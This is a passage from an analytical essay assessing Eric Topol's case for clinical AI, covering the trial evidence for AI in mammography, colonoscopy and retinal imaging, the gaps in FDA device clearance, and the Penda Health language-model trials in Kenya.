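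Topol knows the argument about overdiagnosis well. He told the story of South Korea's thyroid cancers in 2023, and had called for an end to mammography screening as countries currently practise it in an earlier Medscape column. The radiologist Daniel Kopans replied that the column misstated the facts and played down the lives that screening saves, according to AuntMinnie's *Kopans rebuts Topol on breast screening; calming kids before MRIs; knee MRI*. Yet the February 2026 essay does not discuss overdiagnosis, though it does address the objection that nobody has shown better survival with AI. Topol replies that it is "not hard to connect the dots" from the interval cancers, and that few trials with major health outcomes have had over 100,000 participants. The second point is fair, but the first relies on a difference in interval cancers that may be due to chance. That difference is also a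 much easier test than the outcomes he demanded in 2018.

### Colonoscopy

There are far more trials of AI in colonoscopy, but they measured outcomes further from what matters to patients. The software watches the video during the examination and alerts the doctor to anything that looks like a polyp. Topol counts 44 randomized trials that together show a substantial advantage in finding adenomas, the polyps from which most bowel cancers grow. In the *Daedalus* essay, he counts forty trials and puts the increase in detection of adenomas and polyps at more than 20%. If a doctor would otherwise find an adenoma in 40 out of 100 patients, a 20% increase would raise that to 48. The review *Augmentation or erosion?*, though critical of medical AI in other respects, also describes the evidence for image-reading systems as strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy.

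The main dispute is whether finding more polyps prevents cancer. A removed adenoma cannot turn into cancer, and patients of doctors who find more adenomas have tended to develop fewer bowel cancers afterwards. But most adenomas never become cancer, and the extra ones that software finds are mostly small. Doctors must still remove each one and send it to a laboratory, and the patient may need another colonoscopy sooner. The comparison between doctors doesn't settle the question, because a careful doctor probably finds more large and flat adenomas as well as small ones, whereas software might add mainly small ones.

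A trial with cancer as its endpoint would be enormous. If 5 patients in 1,000 would develop bowel cancer in the ten years after a colonoscopy, and AI prevented one in ten of those cancers, a trial would need about 300,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also take ten years, by which time the software would be obsolete. Topol can reasonably say that polyps are the best endpoint likely to be available. But however many trials count polyps, the claim that AI prevents cancer would still be inferred from the number of polyps found.

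### Predictions from retinal photographs and other scans

Topol moves much further from his own standard with retinal photographs. The IDx trial of 2018 tested whether AI could detect diabetic eye disease in them. He now urges a more ambitious use of the same kind of image, which is to estimate the risk of heart disease, stroke, kidney disease, Parkinson's and Alzheimer's. Researchers train these models on large collections of images, and RETFound, one of the best known, was trained on 1.6 million. A newer model, Reti-Pioneer, adds thyroid disease, gout and osteoporosis. Topol says that software could report on more than 15 conditions after every eye examination, for about a dollar or for free, and he blames reimbursement and a lack of coordination for the failure to do this.

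The evidence Topol describes for this is about prediction. He cites no randomized trial in which people who got a retinal risk report did better than people who did not, and no study that measured recipients' health afterwards. He is more careful in *Daedalus*, where he says that moving such hidden signals in medical images into practice "will require further validation". A few months later he listed retinal images, along with mammograms and colonoscopy, as extensively studied tools whose value medicine was disregarding.

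Topol's argument about mammograms has the same gap, because he wants three AI tools applied to each one and MASAI tested only the first. The second, CLARITY Breast, estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from a mammogram that looks normal. In data from ten American health systems, 5.9% of the women it rated high-risk developed cancer, against 1.3% of those at average risk. The ranking is useful, but about 94 of every 100 high-risk women did not get cancer in that time, and those women would still have been candidates for extra scans. Topol concedes that doctors have no standard protocol for women rated high-risk and no proof that the information changes outcomes. The third tool measures calcium in the arteries of the breast, which is associated with a higher risk of heart disease. The studies supporting it followed women over several years. They can show that calcium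 predicts heart disease, but not that telling women about it prevents the disease.

Looking for heart disease on a mammogram is an example of opportunistic AI, which searches a scan for diseases other than the one the doctor ordered it for. Pancreatic cancer is the most appealing target because doctors usually find it too late to cure. Topol cites a new multicentre study in which AI detected 73% of hidden pancreatic cancers and radiologists detected 39%. The AI detected them a median of 475 days early, and the study included external validation. He adds that in China a tool called PANDA is becoming routine on chest and abdominal CT scans taken for other reasons.

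A figure like 475 days almost certainly comes from retrospective data, because researchers can calculate how much earlier the AI would have flagged a cancer only by running it on old scans from patients whose diagnosis dates are known. Nobody acted on those flags, so the study could not show whether earlier treatment would have saved anyone. Even in a prospective study, survival after diagnosis would be misleading without a control group, because a patient who was diagnosed 475 days sooner but died on the same day they would have otherwise would appear to have survived 475 days longer.

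False alarms could also be a serious problem, because hidden pancreatic cancer is rare. Suppose 100,000 people have an abdominal scan for some other reason and 100 of them have the cancer. At the reported sensitivities, the AI would find 73 of the cancers and radiologists 39. If the AI's specificity were 95%, it would also flag 4,995 people without the cancer, and fewer than 2 in 100 alarms would be correct. At 99%, there would be 999 false alarms, and about 7 in 100 alarms would be correct. The people flagged would need further scans, and some would have a needle put into the pancreas. Finding 34 more cancers might be worth this, but only if finding them earlier lets patients live longer, which a randomized trial would test. In his essay, Topol asks why patients can get an experimental pancreatic cancer drug but not the AI. One answer is that doctors give the drug to people who are known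 to have the disease.

### The evidence behind authorized devices

Topol says that randomized trials have validated AI's reading of medical images. That is fair for detection in mammography and colonoscopy, but not for most of the products on sale. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 (2.5%) to a registered trial, and only three to a trial whose primary endpoint was a patient outcome. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices were linked to trials. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials.

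The figure of 34 is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries of each device, which would usually miss a trial that started after the device went on sale, and they acknowledge that they may have missed some. Topol's 44 colonoscopy trials already outnumber their total for all of medicine, though some may have tested systems the FDA never authorized. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* gives a higher count from the same kind of document, reporting that 33 of 717 radiology devices (5%) had some prospective testing. On the other hand, Abulibdeh and colleagues classified four of their 34 trials as retrospective. A better search would probably raise the figure of three much less, because they do not count accuracy as a patient outcome, and few trials of medical AI have measured anything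 closer to patients' health. The Taiwan electrocardiogram trial is an exception.

The FDA had authorized 950 AI devices by June 2024, 97% of them through a route called 510(k), which requires a company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. For software that reads X-rays, a test on stored images can be enough, because the company has to show only that the new product performs about as well as the old one, not that either helps patients. The older product may have been authorized the same way, so a long series of devices can reach the market without a prospective trial of any of them. FDA guidance recommends such trials but does not require them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* shows the result for 691 devices. Companies disclosed how they had collected their test data for only 305, and for 252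 of those (83%) the data were retrospective. Six devices had a randomized trial.

Topol criticizes this "low-bar clearance", which may also partly explain why hospitals neglect the tools he favours. A hospital cannot tell from FDA clearance whether a product was tested in a trial of 100,000 women, as Transpara was, or only on archived images.

### Payment and other reasons for slow adoption

Topol attributes the low use mainly to money. In the United States, he writes, AI reading of a screening mammogram is available only from RadNet, a chain with more than 400 locations in eight states, and the patient pays $40 because insurance does not cover it. A report on calcium in the breast arteries can add up to $120. He calls these charges unacceptable and suggests paying the software company about $1 per mammogram. Americans have over 40 million mammograms a year, and AI reading of all of them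 would cost about $1.6 billion at $40 each, or $40 million at $1. If AI found as many extra cancers in American clinics as in the Swedish ones, about 1.4 per 1,000 women, each would cost about $28,000 to find at the current fee and $700 at his.

Abulibdeh and colleagues also blame payment, but for nearly the opposite reason. They say insurers cover FDA-cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown a benefit, so a company earns little by running a trial. Coverage varies by product, so both complaints may be accurate. They propose tying payment to demonstrated clinical benefit. That might help Topol's case for mammography if insurers counted finding more cancers as a benefit, but insurers wouldn't pay for retinal risk reports until someone ran the trials.

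Adoption in Europe gives some support to the view that incentives matter more than evidence. Several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, largely because they are short of staff, according to the news site ScienceBlog. DenseBreast-info, an educational site about breast screening, says AI replaces the second reader in Europe. A programme that has two radiologists read each mammogram can therefore save much of one radiologist's time with AI. An American clinic uses only one radiologist per mammogram, so it must pay for both the software and the radiologist unless it lets the AI clear low-risk scans alone. Topol expects that letting AI clear the lowest-risk scans would save a lot of work in the United States too, but MASAI did not test this, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

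## Language models in wide use before clinical trials, 2023 to 2026

Doctors and patients began using language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, before anyone had shown in a trial that the models improve health. Topol wants prospective studies of language models that help make critical diagnoses or choose treatments. He wants these studies to be "ideally randomized, but at the very least rigorous and large", with independent judges assessing the patients' outcomes.

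Topol does not ask for prospective or randomized validation when AI is used to summarize charts, find relevant publications, handle insurance paperwork, or help a patient prepare for a visit or understand a prescription. He regards many of these uses as an extension of a web search. In practice, they are hard to separate from the uses he thinks need validation, because a single chat can move from explaining a lab result to suggesting what caused it, and a doctor who looks up publications about a drug may be about to prescribe it. Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, describes OpenEvidence, a platform that finds medical evidence for clinicians, as a dominant player in decisions at the point of care.

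Topol takes his figures on doctors' use from a March 2026 American Medical Association survey of 1,700 doctors. He reports that 72% used generative AI for at least one purpose and 35% used it for decisions about patient care. His standard applies only to the second group, which would be about 350,000 American doctors if the sample is representative. But doctors interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, and the figure doesn't show how often those doctors use it.

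Estimates of public use are less precise. Between 32% and 73% of adults asked a chatbot about health in the past year, depending on the survey, probably because the survey questions differed. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people bring health and wellness questions to ChatGPT each week. That count includes people asking about insurance and healthy habits, uses that Topol would mostly exempt from his demand for validation.

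### Written cases and simulated patients

Most of the evidence comes from tests without patients. Handler cites a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI, in which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data. High scores on such questions can depend on the format. In a 2025 experiment, researchers changed multiple-choice questions so that the correct option became "none of the other answers". The accuracy of leading models fell sharply, in some cases by more than a third, although the medical reasoning required was the same. In another study, performance fell when models had to ask follow-up questions or work with incomplete information, as doctors do with most new patients.

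*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), an early version of a paper published in *Science* in 2026, describes five experiments that compared a language model with hundreds of doctors on difficult written cases. In a further study, the model and human experts gave second opinions on randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital at three points: triage, the first examination by a doctor, and admission. The model did better than the doctors throughout. Topol calls the emergency-room part a simulation and singles out the better triage decisions by o1, an OpenAI model.

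The study used a random sample of patients but was not a randomized trial, so it can't show whether the model's opinions would have improved their care. Raj Manrai, one of the senior authors, said the results showed a need for prospective clinical trials.

Chatbots have done worse in tests of how well they help patients. In one study, ChatGPT Health had to advise simulated patients whether to stay at home or go to the emergency room. Topol reports that it made blatant errors about emergencies, including impending respiratory failure and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

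He also cites a randomized trial in which members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. Those with a language model's help did not do well, and the researchers recommended testing such systems with human users before public release. Because the illnesses were invented, the trial measured whether people can get good advice from a chatbot, not whether the advice made them healthier. Its results may be too pessimistic, since people who are really ill know more about their symptoms than people reading a description. But Topol also mentions a finding that people report their symptoms less well to an AI than to a doctor, which would help explain how a model can do well on a carefully written case and badly with the public.

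### Studies in clinics

Google's AMIE, a chatbot that takes a patient's medical history and suggests diagnoses, was tested in a small study with real patients. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors watched every chat and never had to stop one for the preset safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. With only 98 chats, this result is still compatible with a true rate of such stops of up to about 3%.

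*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) found that AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the primary care doctors, even though AMIE had only the text chat and could not see medical records. This is good evidence that AMIE can reason about real patients. But the study took place at one hospital and was funded by Google's parent company. It also had no comparison group of patients who went without AMIE, so it does not show that anyone was better off because of it.

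A randomized trial in eye care comes closer to what Topol wants. He reports that ophthalmologists who used the AI correctly diagnosed 92.2% of cases, against 75.4% for those who did not. If that holds up elsewhere, it is a very large effect, about one more correct diagnosis for every six patients. But the trial ran at a single centre, and a correct diagnosis is still a surrogate for better eyesight.

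### The Penda Health studies in Kenya

The best evidence on patient outcomes comes from Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and work without a doctor at hand. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes for mistakes as they type. A green tick means it found no mistakes, a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore, and a red alert stops the clinician from continuing until they have read it.

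*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not. A more independent team followed with a cluster-randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), which randomized clinical officers instead of patients. The primary endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

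| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Visits or patients | 39,849 | 9,347 analysed |
| Clinicians | 106 | 103 |
| Care, judged from the notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 74% higher, of an appropriate treatment plan 71% higher |
| Patient result with AI | 3.8% not feeling better | 2.2% treatment failure |
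| Patient result without AI | 4.3% not feeling better | 2.0% treatment failure |
| Statistically significant for patients? | No | No |

In the trial's main result, slightly more patients had a treatment failure with the AI, yet the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which means 23% lower odds of failure. This is probably because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the AI and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at Zimmerman tended to do worse for other reasons, the raw totals would make the AI look worse than it was, and adjusting for differences between clinics removes much of that distortion.

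The adjustment is sensible, and the estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. But the confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, and the raw counts show no decrease. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, published in July 2026, mentions a 23% decrease in treatment failures and rightly adds that it was not statistically significant.

One would expect this result from Topol's argument. Experts judged the diagnoses and plans to be clearly better, but the trial could not show that patients did better. Part of the gap may exist because the experts judged quality from the notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes will improve the grades even where the care stays the same. Agweyu and colleagues found no improvement in the specific decisions they looked at, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics or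 whether people with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment.

The trial also shows that Topol's standard is hard to meet in primary care, where few patients come to measurable harm within two weeks. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. A trial of roughly that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.8%. If the true reduction were 23%, about 27,000 patients might be enough, three times as many as the trial had. Both calculations ignore the similarity between patients of the same clinician, which would raise the number needed.

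Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to show up. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a whoosh, which turned out to be caused by a congenital heart defect. If she had sent him home, his cold would probably have cleared up within 14 days and he would have counted as a success. The endpoint could therefore miss such cases, though one story can't establish that they are common.

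Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed primary endpoint for a tool that covers every disease. Topol's demand for evidence on health outcomes is easier to meet for a heart alert like the one in Taiwan, used for very sick hospital patients, than for a general assistant in a clinic where many patients have coughs and fevers. The Kenyan trial ruled out both a large benefit and a large increase in treatment failures, which no test on written cases could have done, so it doesn't refute his demand. But it suggests that applying the demand strictly would delay many useful tools for a very long time.

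### Whether trials of old models still count

The models tested in a paper are usually out of date by the time it comes out. Topol gives the example of o1, a text-only model that was still the subject of a new paper when GPT-5.5, which also handles images, was current. OpenAI has since released newer models. Topol worries that the delay lets enthusiasts excuse any poor result, and he says those who think the newer model is better should prove it and quickly publish the results as a preprint.

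Topol co-authored a stress test with altered questions in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, and critics raised the same complaint about it. A newer model scored higher in an outside rerun, 79 out of 100 against 69. This supports the critics' complaint about the scores, but Topol has distrusted question scores as evidence since 2018.

Preprints would help less than he implies. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, the researchers submitted their paper that December, and the journal accepted it in June 2026. A preprint can save the half-year of review, but it can't shorten the trial or the analysis. GPT-4o was no longer OpenAI's strongest model even before the trial began. Penda had chosen it partly for its speed, because advice that arrives after the clinician has talked to the patient is of little use.

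How much a newer model would change the Kenyan trial's result depends on why the old one fell short. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. A better model might detect problems that GPT-4o missed, but it could do little when clinicians don't take good advice. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer versions to do better. That seems right for the quality of the advice, but the findings about how clinicians respond and how rarely patients come to harm should last longer.

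The objection is stronger for the ten-scenario trial. If people failed because they left out important symptoms, a newer model that asks better questions could fix that.

Dismissing the bad results because the models were old would also mean dismissing the good ones, including those from *Science*. Topol still relies on the Swedish mammography trial, though its AI has changed substantially since, so he accepts that evidence can remain valid after the software changes.

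A trial could also test the tool instead of the model. Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult so that Penda can easily swap in another model. Researchers could keep randomizing clinicians while Penda upgrades the model, so the result would apply to an assistant that is kept up to date. That result would be an average over several versions, and researchers would have to check each new version on stored cases first in case it was worse. At the pace of the Kenyan trial, enrolling 139,000 patients would take more than three years, so a trial of that size could hardly avoid upgrades. But Penda has over 1,000 patient visits a day, and it could reach that number in about five months if nearly all of them counted.

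### The cost of waiting

Waiting for trials also does harm, and in places like Nairobi the harm may be great. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that, in poorer countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system, so a tool that prevents clinicians' mistakes could save many lives. The AI also cost only 4 cents per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, though that saving doesn't account for the other costs of running the system.

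The trial's best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. Over a year of Penda's visits, that would prevent about 1,800 failures, although the interval around the estimate runs from about 4,700 prevented to a few hundred caused. Someone who has to decide now could reasonably switch the tool on. Mateen is already working to bring it to other health systems. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital who took no part in the study, warned in NPR's report that even approved AI can cause harm and needs continuing oversight. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* is similarly cautious, presenting AI as a possible bridge to better primary care but questioning whether its promoters are honest about how much remains to be done.

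This argument is strongest for a tool like AI Consult, which checks the work of a clinician who stays in charge. It is much weaker for a chatbot that tells people at home whether they need an ambulance, because nobody is there to catch its mistakes. Even a clinician is an imperfect safeguard. Handler describes studies in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice despite being able to detect the error, and made worse decisions than they would have made without it.

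It is too late to withhold language models from the public until the trials are done. It is still undecided whether hospitals will build them into care, whether companies may market them for diagnosis, and whether anyone will measure the results. A health system that can't give every clinic the tool at once could introduce it as a stepped-wedge trial and learn whether it works without further delaying access.

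Topol argues for patience by comparing language models in medicine with Waymo, the driverless car company. Waymo started in 2009 and, he writes, needed more than 15 years of rigorous work to show that its cars have over 90% fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Language models have been in medicine for only a few years. The comparison supports measuring harm directly, because Waymo counts crashes instead of scores on a driving exam. But Waymo got its evidence by putting cars on public roads, in a few places at first, and changing the software while it counted crashes, rather than from a randomized trial before launch. A crash is also much easier to notice than a missed diagnosis, which may come to light years later at another hospital, or never. If medicine followed Waymo's example, it would introduce language models gradually and track what happened to every patient, which is less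 than a randomized trial before adoption but far more than most hospitals or chatbot companies do now.
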